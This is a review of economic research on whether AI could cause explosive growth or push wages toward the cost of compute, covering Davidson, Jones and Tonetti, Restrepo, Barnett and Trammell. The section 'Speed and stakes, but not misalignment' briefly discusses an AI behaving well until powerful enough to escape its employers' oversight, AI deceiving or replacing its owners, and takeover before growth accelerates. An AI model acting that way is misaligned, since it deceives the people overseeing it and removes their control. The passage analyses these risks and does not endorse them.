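where f is the share of tasks left to humans and ε is the elasticity. Davidson's elasticity of two thirds gives 4. To get Jones's 1.5, the elasticity would have to be about 0.37. Both figures leave out the people whom AI has replaced. Erdil and Besiroglu let them move to the remaining tasks, which multiplies the gain by 1/f, here 2. Output then rises eightfold with Davidson's elasticity, and it at least doubles however poorly tasks substitute for one another. Jones's figure therefore looks too low for an economy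 in which workers can change jobs, though even an eightfold rise would sustain 30% growth for only eight years.

By the end, much of the dispute was about how long 30% annual growth could last. A century of it would make people 250 billion times richer, which Jones considered practically the same as a singularity. He found a decade of it more plausible, and Davidson agreed that the longer it had to last, the less likely it was.

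Other reviewers questioned whether output was the right thing to measure. One saw almost no chance of explosive growth in output, even if AI could do every task, because people that rich would work less and buy things made slowly by hand. In *Comments on GWP Growth*, Korinek imagined humans on one island selling oil to AIs on another and buying their services. The AI economy nearly doubles every year, but human output grows only modestly, because AI services are a small part of what people buy and the AIs' demand for energy drives up energy prices. Korinek, who later modeled explosive growth with Davidson, Halperin and Houlden (2026), considered this one of the central scenarios. He also warned that growth models cannot predict when transformative AI will arrive, since they produce explosive growth only once machines can replace labor.

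### Nine objections

Two years later Erdil and Besiroglu, researchers at the forecasting group Epoch AI, reviewed the debate with support from Open Philanthropy. They added an argument that needs no new technology. On a common estimate of the brain's computing power, hardware to run an AI worker would cost about $15,000. At that price, an economy that invests 20% of its output could multiply its workforce fast enough to grow by 30% a year. If the brain does ten times as much computation as that estimate, the argument fails at 2023 prices.

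They then judged how likely each of nine objections was to prevent explosive growth, supposing that AI could do most or all human work.

| Objection | Their reply | Would it prevent explosive growth? |
|---|---|---|
| Governments will restrict AI | This would take lasting worldwide cooperation against huge incentives. England failed to keep its industrial machinery to itself | Unlikely |
| Land, energy or equipment will run short | Energy use could rise about a thousandfold and built-up land more than sixtyfold | Unlikely |
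| Automation will be gradual | The last tasks bring the largest gains, so growth would still surge at the end | Unlikely |
| Misaligned AI will be too unreliable to use | People would have to keep about a quarter of all tasks, and other tasks would have to be very poor substitutes | Unlikely |
| Official statistics will miss the growth | Past estimates in rich countries show no consistent bias | Unlikely |
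| Research will be harder than expected | Adding AI workers could be enough | Very unlikely |
| People will prefer human services | Even if they reserve a quarter of tasks for humans, output could rise eightfold | Very unlikely |
| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | None of them let investors add to the supply of labor | Very unlikely |
| Physical laws limit production | The limits are too far away to matter this century | Very unlikely |

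Even if each obstacle is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, together they can be likely to prevent it. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the objections tend to succeed or fail together, because an AI workforce clever enough to overcome one bottleneck would probably overcome others. They conclude that explosive growth is about as likely as not if AGI arrives this century, somewhat higher than Davidson's "more than one third". The verdicts in the table are Erdil and Besiroglu's own judgments, based on models that extend far beyond any observed economy.

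### Speed and stakes, but not misalignment

Davidson said explicitly that the research would inform spending on AI's risks, since the case for spending is stronger if AI's impact is larger or comes sooner. Karnofsky similarly argues in Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI* that the sooner AI can automate scientific progress, the more important it is to prepare now.

Neither point bears on whether AI would do what people want. In Davidson's loop, AI systems produce output and ideas, and the equations are the same whether those systems serve their owners, deceive them or eventually replace them. One of the commissioned reviewers asked why anyone should expect humans to stay in charge once AI was producing the ideas, but no one could answer that from the growth models. The case for working on misalignment needed a separate estimate of how likely AI was to escape human control. Eliezer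 Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligent AI would probably destroy humanity, treats timelines and the chance of ruin as separate questions in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a forum post from December 2025. He faults Open Philanthropy's estimates of both and believes that both guided its funding.

Erdil and Besiroglu treat misalignment as something that slows growth. Firms will not give important work to an AI that invents facts or ignores instructions, so people keep more of the tasks. This makes sense for failures that employers can see. But a misaligned AI might behave well until it was powerful enough not to need its employers' approval. Until then it would be as productive as an aligned one, so no slowdown in growth would reveal the problem. Erdil and Besiroglu mention this possibility among their open questions and say the evidence is too weak to take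 it for granted.

Kokotajlo argues in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that AI could take over before world output accelerates. If he is right, an economist who proved that 30% growth was impossible would refute Cotra's forecast as she defined it, but not the fear that led Open Philanthropy to ask for a forecast.

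## Will AI cause explosive growth, or will bottlenecks hold it back?

Economists on both sides of this debate accept that growth could explode once machines do every task. They disagree about the years before that, when machines do most tasks and people do the rest. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford argue that the tasks left to people, which they call weak links, will keep growth close to normal for decades. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek argue that AI could speed up its own development enough to overcome such limits.

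### Acemoglu's low estimate

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), MIT economist and Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu asked the narrower question of how much AI would raise total factor productivity within ten years. Total factor productivity is output relative to all inputs combined, so it rises when a country produces more with the same workers and machines.

Acemoglu estimated the productivity gain from AI by multiplying the share of work it would take over by the saving on that work. He estimated that AI could affect about 20% of tasks and that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those tasks within a decade, or 4.6% of all tasks. On these tasks, AI would save about 27% of labor costs, or 14% of total costs. Multiplying 4.6% by 14% gives a gain of roughly 0.7% over ten years, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some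 of these inputs and arrived at 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times as much.

The savings figure came from experiments with early chatbots, which helped people write documents or answer customers. The 23% came from a study of computer vision. Acemoglu also left out any effect of AI on the pace of science because he expected little within ten years. The estimate is reasonable for slow adoption of the AI of 2023, but it doesn't cover AI that does whole jobs or runs its own research.

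### Automation since 1950

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, first model past automation by dividing production into tasks, such as tilling the soil or planting seed, that either a person or a machine can do. A firm automates a task when a machine becomes cheaper than a person. The two cost the same at that moment, so switching saves nothing at first. The gain comes later, as machines keep improving while people get only slightly better at the same task. Jones and Tonetti estimate that in American business machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. At that rate, a machine that costs as much as a worker when the firm switches will cost about half as much as the worker 20 years later.

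Jones and Tonetti estimate how much automation mattered by imagining that American firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they already used. At least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would have disappeared. When they instead stop new automation in a single industry from 1987, the loss is 20% in computer manufacturing, 50% in retail and in software, and 57% in motor vehicles. They have given rounder figures in talks. Their slides from January 2026 put automation's share of past growth at more than half, and *Past Automation and Future*, Balsinde's summary of a February talk, puts it at around half.

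These figures depend on what Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement". No statistical office records which tasks machines do, so the two economists had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one in each decade. By its estimates, machines did a third of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023, so firms automated about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year. If the true pace was half that, the minimum advantage of machines over people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and the evidence that automation drove growth almost disappears.

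The other important number is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.3, which makes tasks very poor substitutes and Baumol's cost disease severe. As evidence, they cite the share of business income that pays for computers, which fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though a chip today has 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, that share should have risen.

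### Infinite software

Jones illustrates weak links with a striking example: software is 2% of the American economy, so an infinite amount of it would make Americans only about 2% richer. The number follows from a short calculation. Put all tasks into two groups, software (S) and everything else (R). Output Y then satisfies

Y^ρ = aS^ρ + bR^ρ, with ρ = (ε − 1)/ε

where ε is the elasticity of substitution and a and b are fixed weights. In a competitive market, each term's share of the total equals that group's share of income, so the software term is 2% of the total and the other term is 98%. When ε is below one, ρ is negative, and a negative power of an infinite quantity is zero. Infinite software therefore removes the first term and leaves 98% of the old total:

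new Y / old Y = 0.98^(1/ρ)

If the elasticity ε is one half, ρ is −1, and output rises by a factor of 1/0.98, or about 2%. The result depends heavily on the elasticity, especially when a larger part of the economy is automated. Benjamin Jones and Davidson argued over the same formula when they disagreed about automating half of all tasks. Jones and Tonetti also consider AI that does all cognitive work, which they assume earns a third of national income.

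| Elasticity of substitution | Gain from infinite software | Gain from infinite cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

The familiar 2% thus depends on an elasticity of 0.5, and Jones and Tonetti's preferred value of 0.3 gives less than 1%. Jones is more pessimistic still in the published version of his essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. According to Conversable Economist, a blog by the managing editor of the journal that published the essay, he calculates that AI could replace half of all inputs and raise output by only 19%, which implies an elasticity of about 0.2.

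The formula leaves out two things that would raise the gain. The first is the work that displaced workers could do elsewhere. If programmers and their equipment were equally productive at other tasks, the 2% gain would become 4%, and the 50% gain for cognitive work would become 125%. The second is faster research, which is the main reason people expect explosive growth.

### Jones and Tonetti's simulated futures

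Jones and Tonetti add research to their simulations of the future. Society spends part of its output on research, and new ideas improve machines much more than they improve people. The better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and pays for more research. They simulate this loop, which they call a flywheel, at two speeds, one based on American business as a whole and the other on the computer industry.

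| | AI continues the past | All machines improve like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly gain over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Economic growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Above 6% by 2030, almost 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above its old trend in 2060 | Infinite shortly before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

The numbers are preliminary and have changed. In the January numbers, income in the slow scenario is 19% above trend in 2060, assuming an elasticity of one half. In Jones's May slides, growth in the fast scenario reaches 13% by 2040.

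Each scenario has three possible endings. If machines eventually take over every task, growth explodes. If 3% of tasks always need a person, growth ultimately falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people get better at those tasks. In the middle case, the share of tasks that need a person shrinks toward zero but never reaches it. In the slow scenario, the three paths look the same for the next 75 years, so nobody could use this century's growth statistics to tell which one the economy was on.

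Jones also argues from history, noting that American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, antibiotics, the computer and the internet. Those inventions may only have kept growth from slowing, and AI may do the same. People have 100 million times as much computing power on their desks as in the 1970s but are nowhere near 100 million times as productive, which Jones explains by observing that someone must still decide which calculation to run. Self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after they completed a desert race in 2005. Jones nevertheless expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020, and warns that the dangers may arrive before the benefits.

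### The case for an explosion

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend Good's intelligence explosion to include several kinds of research that help one another. In the technological feedback loop, better algorithms make AI researchers more productive and better chips let firms run more of them. Those researchers then improve both algorithms and chips. In the economic loop, AI raises output, and the extra output pays for more research and more computers. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the diminishing returns to research.

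Suppose 1% more AI labor leads, after one trip around the loops, to another 0.5%. The next trip adds 0.25%, and the total never passes 2%. If each 1% instead leads to another 1.1%, each trip adds more than the one before, and growth accelerates without limit.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues explain in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column for general readers, that the amount of automation needed for explosive growth depends on the labor share, how fast returns to research diminish, and the share of tasks that AI does in each sector. If AI takes over the same share of tasks in every sector, 13% is enough for explosive growth, and 8% would double the long-run growth rate. Erdil and Besiroglu's simpler condition, β + r > 1, would require AI to do about half of all work. The 13% threshold is lower in large part because returns to research have diminished far more slowly in computer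 hardware than elsewhere. Automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in the production of ordinary goods.

In their best-known simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and output becomes infinite within six years. They base the simulation on recent trends. The world's stock of AI chips has doubled every seven months since 2022, and better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by about two thirds a year.

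Both the 13% and the six years assume an elasticity of exactly one, so enough AI labor can always make up for a shortage of human labor and no bottleneck can hold output back. If tasks are poor substitutes, each addition to the AI workforce contributes less than the one before, and the feedback loops weaken with each cycle. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this and consider such bottlenecks important, but they argue that an explosion is still possible if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough. They also note that an economy just past the threshold could take many decades to explode.

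The software loop could run fastest because better algorithms require no new factories, but it is also the least certain to sustain accelerating progress. *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, from Forethought, the research group where Davidson works, gives it a subjective probability of about 50% of doing so by itself. The probability is about 65% for better chip technology and 80% for building more chips, also subjective estimates.

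### Can a million AI researchers work at once?

Even inside AI research, adding workers may stop helping. The standard models all assume that if doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by some proportion, every further doubling will do the same. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (July 2026), Philip Trammell, by then head of economics at Epoch AI, finds this implausible. A second team that discovers the same idea as the first adds nothing, whereas a second identical factory doubles output. And no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find an improvement, install it and test it before they can build on it.

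AI research has the same problem. Some calculations in a training run must wait for earlier ones, and more chips allow more runs at once without making any single run shorter. A million AI researchers also need a million different useful tasks and some way to learn from one another's results. Trammell therefore adds a variable to the model for the technology of working in parallel, which includes tools for coordinating teams of AI agents. Progress then depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the technology for using them in parallel.

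If the number of AI researchers could double every six months but the number who can usefully work together doubled only every two years, most of the new ones would soon be idle or repeating work. If coordination improves as fast as the workforce grows, the usual conclusions hold. If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows, but still faster than AI improves, an explosion comes later. If it improves more slowly still, automating research may raise the growth rate once without making it keep rising.

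Trammell still thinks that automated research will probably lead to a technological explosion, because AI researchers can share code and experience instantly and could become more intelligent as well as more numerous. The argument mainly undermines forecasts of when it will happen. Algorithms have improved quickly relative to the effort involved, but all of that evidence comes from a time when researchers were scarce. Almost nobody has studied the point at which adding more AI agents to a problem stops helping. Trammell suggests measuring it by giving larger and larger teams of agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time.

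### How soon will machines reach the last tasks?

The two famous numbers hardly contradict each other, because each comes from a calculation that omits the other side's main concern. "2% richer" holds the set of automated tasks fixed and leaves out research. "Six years" leaves out weak links. In their full models, both groups find that the outcome depends on how well tasks substitute for one another and how fast machines take over the remaining ones. Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of the feedback with a number that is roughly

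Φ = (h + x/(1 − ε)) / g

where h is the rate at which people get better at their tasks, x is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and g is the present growth rate of output. In the ending where the human share shrinks toward zero, growth explodes if Φ is above one. With h at 0.5%, g at 3%, ε at 0.3 and the historical x of 1.7%, Φ is just below one. With the computer industry's x of about 4%, it is about two. So even the cautious scenario is close to the line, and in the very long run its growth rate climbs to 19% a year.

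The speed of automation also determines whether people alive now would notice. ChatGPT estimated that people still did about 19% of tasks in 2023. If machines take over 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year, the human share will take about 170 years to fall to 1%. At the computer industry's pace it would take about 70 years, and at 30% a year about eight.

The blog Bayesian Investor attributes almost all of the disagreement to this rate. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people will probably still do for at least several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten classroom and helping a confused dementia patient through the night. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks are needed for economic growth, and so predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040. Once robots can do general physical work, people are no longer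 the weak links, and the elasticity of substitution between human and machine tasks stops mattering. Energy or land might still limit growth. The prediction depends on whether AI's rapid progress at cognitive work carries over to physical work, and Bayesian Investor offers little evidence that it will beyond early results in robot dexterity.

A more technical criticism is that almost nothing in Jones and Tonetti's model is specific to AI. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) notes that in the model, new ideas improve machines at all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where the profits are. The model also has a single stock of ideas, so AI cannot improve itself faster than it improves everything else. It has no digital workers whom investors can multiply. Changing any of these assumptions would tend to speed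 up growth, but the essay does not model by how much.

*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) presents a model in which machines do catch up at the bottlenecks, because they get better at a task as they gather data on it. When tasks are poor substitutes, the tasks with the least data slow growth, but firms also put more of their capital into them. Machines then improve fast enough at the next task in line for automation to keep advancing, and capital's share of income rises despite the cost disease.

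### How close is AI to doing its own research?

The first premise of the six-year simulation, that AI does all research on software, is no longer remote. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a more than 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, says he holds this view reluctantly. Lermen (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted an autonomous research intern by late 2026 and a fully automated research system by 2028, but cautions that such statements come from companies with something to sell. At the start of 2026, according to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, some observers saw the beginning of Good's feedback loop, while others saw people using ordinary tools.

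AI is getting better at the skills used in AI research. By early 2026 an Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.5, did better than any human on the company's two-hour coding exam, as Jones notes. METR, a research group that tests AI models, has found that AI can complete increasingly long tasks, and Bayesian Investor sees roughly the same pattern in many other tests. Anthropic and OpenAI have said they plan to use their models to develop the next ones, according to Davidson and colleagues. But tests like these measure what AI can do on set problems, not what share of AI research it does.

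If AI took over a quarter of the tasks in AI research within a year, that would be far faster than the 1.7% of remaining tasks a year that Jones and Tonetti find in American history, and their slow scenario would be a poor guide to this kind of work. But AI research has weak links too. Even if AI did that quarter instantly and at no cost, research would be only 33% faster, assuming an elasticity of substitution between tasks of one half, or 78% faster if the researchers it freed all moved to the other tasks.

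A shortage of different ideas may be one such weak link. Trammell points out that copies of the same model tend to share the same biases, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Even if AI developers solve this problem, the six-year simulation also requires AI to do 5% of the tasks in every other sector, and then enough additional tasks to stay ahead of the bottlenecks. Progress inside AI companies is weak evidence about how quickly AI will take over tasks in hospitals, on building sites and in chip factories.

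## Could AGI push wages down to the cost of compute?

Full automation could make workers richer even as their share of income collapses. If AGI makes output 100 times larger while the labor share falls from 60% to 1%, total pay rises by two thirds. If the share falls to 0.1% instead, total pay drops by more than 80%. In a February 2025 forum post, *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, Trammell shows that whether output growth outweighs the fall in labor's share depends on a model's assumptions.

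Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz wrote about this problem in a 2019 book chapter on AI, income distribution and unemployment. They considered worker-replacing technology, which does a worker's job instead of making the worker more productive. In one result, as Trammell and Korinek summarize it, production needs an input that nobody can make more of, such as land, and nothing substitutes well for it. That input eventually limits output no matter how many machines people build. Its owners then receive nearly all income, and both workers and machine owners lose out.

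### Wages can peak before full automation

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) examine how wages change on the way to full automation. They break work into very small tasks, such as reading a student's facial expression, and rank them by how much computation a machine needs to do them. As computing improves, machines take over harder and harder tasks. New occupations don't protect workers from this, because they recombine old tasks. Prompt engineering, for example, consists of deciding what you want, writing it down and judging the result.

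Automation puts plentiful machines to work on more tasks, which raises output and makes the remaining human work more valuable. It also crowds workers into fewer tasks, which pushes wages down. The gain in output is the stronger effect at first, so wages rise before they fall.

In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, the economy has ten units of capital per worker, and tasks are very poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of 0.2. Their formulas give the following figures, where 1 is the wage without automation.

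| Share of tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 82% | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| 88% | 10.7 | 3.4 |
| 91% or more | 11 | 1 |

Wages fall 85% from their peak as the share of tasks machines can do rises from 82% to 91%, even though only people can do the remaining 9%. At 91%, ten units of capital cover ten elevenths of the tasks and one unit of labor covers the last eleventh, so every task gets the same amount of work and labor is no longer scarcer than capital. If machines can do more than that, some people have to do tasks that machines also do, and they earn only as much as a machine does. The threshold depends on the ratio of capital to labor, not on the elasticity. The weak links that Jones and Tonetti describe therefore keep wages up only as long as there are too few people to do them.

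More investment would postpone the collapse, so wages depend on how fast capital accumulates relative to automation. With the values Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, capital can grow by 18% a year in the long run. Suppose there are always some harder tasks left. If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, wages grow by about 2% a year, close to the historical rate. Faster automation at first raises wage growth, and at 9% a year wages grow as fast as capital. Beyond 9%, wage growth slows, and above 18% wages collapse. Jones and Tonetti's historical estimate of the automation rate for American business is 1.7% a year, far below both thresholds.

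But the brain's computing power is finite, so there may be a limit to how complex a task people can do. If there is, machines eventually do every task people can, and wages collapse however much people invest. Korinek and Suh simulate full automation within 20 years and within five, the two ends of the range that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023. In the slower case, wages rise a little and then collapse before automation is complete. In the faster case, they collapse after about three years. If AI instead automates many jobs at once but leaves a long tail of hard ones, wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year, when investment has caught up.

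A government could keep wages growing by slowing automation. In the 20-year scenario, it would have to start in year 14. The lost output would be small at first, but would eventually be nearly all of what the economy could have produced.

The initial rise in wages on this path is better supported than the low wage at the end. Korinek and Suh fit a formula to today's economy and extend it to a world where machines are perfect substitutes for people. Trammell objects that other ways of extending the formula are just as reasonable and give arbitrarily different wages. He reports that Korinek agrees there is no particular reason to prefer the one in the paper. In their joint survey, Trammell and Korinek call the initial rise robust but say that a later fall depends on exactly how the transition unfolds.

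### A worker is worth the compute they save

Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, asks where wages settle in the long run. He assumes that AI with enough compute can do any kind of work, including physical work through machines it controls, and that the supply of compute grows without limit.

Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work must expand for the economy to keep growing, and its price rises without limit if it doesn't. Likely examples are producing energy, growing food, moving goods and advancing science. Supplementary work can stay at the same level while everything else grows. His suggested examples are hospitality, crafts, literature and possibly academic economics.

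Compute must eventually do some of every kind of bottleneck work. In *We Won't Be Missed*, a set of slides on the same model, Restrepo imagines that AI makes all the bread and people make all the wine. As compute grows, the supply of bread grows too, but the supply of wine stays the same. If wine is a bottleneck, it becomes so valuable that people start using compute to make wine too.

From then on, a person who makes wine for an hour frees the compute that AI would have needed to make the same wine. That compute can go to any other task. Labor has become another source of compute, so the two can be added together. If there is only one kind of worker, output is

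Y = A(Q + cL)

where Q is the total supply of compute, L is the number of workers, c is the compute AI needs to match one worker, and A is the output that one unit of compute produces. An extra worker adds A × c to output, which in a competitive market is the wage. It equals the value of the compute the worker saves. As on the island with perfect substitutes, adding more machines does nothing for the wage.

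The labor share is

cL / (Q + cL)

and it goes to zero as compute grows. Rough numbers suggest how long that might take. On an estimate Trammell and Korinek use, the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. If AI were as efficient as the brain, Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million human-level researchers. The world's 8 billion people would still be worth 800 times as much compute as those chips. But the stock has doubled about every ten months. If that continued, chips would match humanity in about 8 years, and the formula would put the labor share at 1% in about 14. If matching a person takes 10^18 operations a second, a 1% share is about 22 years away. These dates assume that AGI exists by then and has taken over all bottleneck work.

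Supplementary work would pay no better. If designers earned more than the cost of the compute needed to replace them, firms would replace them. People might keep such jobs forever, but economic growth would never raise their wages.

How wages reach this level depends on what limits automation. If AI can already do the work but chips are scarce, firms replace people gradually and wages change smoothly. If chips are plentiful but the software isn't good enough yet, firms automate each task as soon as a breakthrough makes it possible. In that case, workers earn a large premium for the tasks AI still can't do, and lose it suddenly when AI can do the last of them.

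### Why average wages might not fall

Restrepo nevertheless proves that the average wage after AGI is at least as high as before. If a representative 1% of workers moved to a zone without AGI and worked exactly as people did before it, they would produce output worth what they used to earn, and the rest of the economy would lose output worth what they earn now. If they earned less now than before AGI, the move would raise total output. But competitive markets already maximize output, so no such gain is possible, and average pay cannot have fallen. Some kinds of workers can still lose, as long as others gain at least as much.

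Restrepo's result is compatible with the fall in wages in Korinek and Suh because Restrepo's model has no capital other than compute, and the economy before AGI has no compute. Workers in the zone therefore need only their own labor. In Korinek and Suh's example, wages fall from a peak of 6.8 to 1, which is also what people earned without any automation. Workers end up no worse off than in a world without machines, but much worse off than at the peak, when they had machines to work with. Restrepo's proof is therefore less reassuring for people today, whose wages depend on trucks, offices and factories that mostly belong to someone else.

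The proof also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. If production needs land, the people in the zone must take land away from the AGI economy, and the argument fails. Restrepo expects this to be a limited problem because AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that wages and land rents combined would still rise, though that helps workers only if they own land.

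### What would an hour of work cost?

The compute needed to match a person is so uncertain that its cost could be trivial or enormous. Suppose a chip performing 10^15 operations a second rents for $2 an hour.

| Operations per second needed to match a person | Chips | Cost of an hour's work |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 (Trammell and Korinek) | 1 | $2 |
| 10^16 (low end of the range Restrepo cites) | 10 | $20 |
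| 10^18 (high end) | 1,000 | $2,000 |

With the lowest number, AI would undercut almost every worker in a rich country, while with the highest it would undercut almost nobody until chips became much cheaper. The table shows when AI would start to compete with people on cost, but not what people would earn afterwards, because the price of chips would not stay at $2. An employer who pays a worker $30 an hour would be willing to pay $25 for a chip that does the same job. If there were only enough chips for 10 million AI workers, employers would bid up the rent on chips before wages fell very low.

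Trammell uses this point against the popular argument that nobody will pay a decent wage if a robot can do the same job for a kilowatt-hour of electricity. If a kilowatt-hour can do a day's work, it is worth a day's work, and the owners of power plants can charge accordingly. In Restrepo's model, the price of compute falls as chips become less scarce, but only to A, the value of what a unit of compute can produce, because the trillionth chip is as useful as the billionth.

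Better software does not necessarily lower wages either. If AI needs half as much compute for every task, each worker saves half as much compute, but each unit of compute produces twice as much, so the wage stays the same. In this model, a worker's pay depends on how much compute AI would need to do the job, compared with other jobs. If a plumber's work takes 100 times as much compute as an accountant's, the plumber earns 100 times as much. As Korinek and Suh point out, arithmetic takes a machine almost no computation, while walking over uneven ground takes a great deal.

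### When land or energy is scarce

Wages can fall much further if each new chip is less useful than the last. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, argues that this will probably happen, because production depends on resources such as land and energy that investment cannot expand. He writes output as

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c

where L is labor, including AI workers, K is capital and W is land. The exponents a, b and c add up to 1. Take 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 as an illustration, and suppose that AGI multiplies both labor and capital by 1,000 while land and technology stay the same. Output rises by a factor of 1,000^0.9, or about 500. It is now spread over 1,000 times as many workers, human and artificial, so the wage falls by half.

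In the original example, a thousandfold expansion halves the wage and raises the rent on land 500-fold, so an hour's pay rents only a thousandth as much land as before. A doubling of productivity would cancel the fall in the wage, and with an exponent of 0.05 for land, the wage would fall by only 29%. People can live with half as many manufactured goods, but they need land to grow food. Unless farmers learn to use far less of it, workers could be unable to feed themselves long before their average purchasing power becomes desperately low.

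Wages also fall much more steeply if AI workers multiply faster than the equipment they need. The world's computing power doubles every few years, but doubling the American railroad network would be a huge project. If labor grows 1,000-fold while capital stays fixed, the same formula implies a 94% lower wage.

Barnett thinks research by AI could outpace these pressures for many years. But technology cannot improve forever. Even 1% growth a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, wages would follow the pattern of most of history before the Industrial Revolution, when population growth on limited land kept nearly everyone poor.

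In that older world, wages could not stay below subsistence, because people starved and the resulting shortage of workers pushed wages back up. AI removes this floor, because the number of AI workers can keep growing as long as each one produces enough to pay for its energy, which may cost much less than feeding a person.

Barnett puts the chance that wages will fall below subsistence at about 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100. These are guesses, because the formula doesn't set a date. He does not predict starvation, because people could live on dividends, welfare or charity. The case for an early wage collapse rests mainly on AI workers outnumbering the available equipment, because natural resources are not yet very scarce. Trammell and Korinek report that natural resources earn less than 5% of income, with no clear upward trend, and that people use less than one five-thousandth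 as much energy as the Earth receives from sunlight.

### Does comparative advantage protect wages?

A common reply is that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, even if AI is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can write 100 reports or bake 10 loaves, and a person can write one report or bake one loaf. The AI gives up 10 reports for each loaf it bakes, while the person gives up only one. Total output is highest if the person bakes, so the person still has a job.

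That job may pay almost nothing. If the AI system can make a loaf in six minutes and the baker needs an hour, the baker can earn at most a tenth of what the system earns per hour. If the system rents for 50 cents an hour, the baker makes at most 5 cents an hour. As Barnett says, comparative advantage is compatible with a wage too low to buy food.

Trade ensures that people earn at least as much as they could on their own, provided they keep the resources they would need to do so. Restrepo's argument about a zone without AGI depends on the same condition, and it fails when resources are scarce. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, an episode of their podcast that discusses Restrepo's paper, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin consider the idea that anyone can go into the forest, cut some wood and make a knife. Benzell objects that a sufficiently powerful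 AI might need the wood and take it first. He still thinks it 70% likely that average real wages will be higher a century after AGI than they are now, and Fradkin says about 80%.

Trammell agrees with Barnett that wages reliably fall when there are perfect substitutes for labor and a fixed resource. But he thinks non-economists often assume wages will fall without noticing that this requires the fixed resource. He says economists tend to mistakenly assume that more capital must help workers if it complements labor even slightly, and overlook that investors choose what kind of capital to build.

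Suppose an economy can produce things either with people using equipment, such as trucks and offices, or with robots alone. As robots improve, investors earn more by building robots than by buying trucks for human drivers. They shift money into robots until the remaining trucks earn the same return. People then have less equipment to work with, and their wages fall, even if land is unlimited. Trammell and Korinek call this kind of progress labor-depleting. If equipment earns one third of the income from production that uses people, a fourfold improvement in robots on its own halves wages. In that case, wages rise only if technology that helps people improves more than half as fast as robots do.

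### Will people pay for human service?

Hanson's model allowed for services that customers buy only because a person provides them. Korinek and Suh call such work "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. They also find that enough of this work can keep wages growing after full automation becomes possible.

Trammell shows in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) that even a mild preference could be enough. Suppose the most satisfaction a person can get from machine-made goods is 10, and the most they can get from human services is 1. Satisfaction approaches these limits along the curve

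10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K and L are the amounts of machine-made goods and human services. Each person has one unit of human services. With one unit of machine-made goods, people spend 9% of their income on human services. With five units they spend 52%, and with ten units 99%. They have so many machine-made goods that another one is worth almost nothing, while human services are as scarce as ever.

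The economist Alex Imas expects something like this. In *What will be scarce?*, he predicts that spending and jobs will move to a "relational sector", where customers pay partly for a person's involvement. He compares this to the decline of farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% today. Baumol's cost disease explains only part of such shifts between sectors. According to research Imas cites, rising incomes account for over three quarters of them, because people want different things as they get richer.

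He also has evidence from an experiment with Graelin Mandel, in which people bid for art prints described as human-made or made with AI. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of a human-made print but only 21% to that of an AI-made one. Imas thinks that people want what others cannot have, and that anything AI makes seems easy to copy. He adds that Starbucks tried to run its shops with more automation and fewer workers, decided that this was a mistake, and began hiring more baristas.

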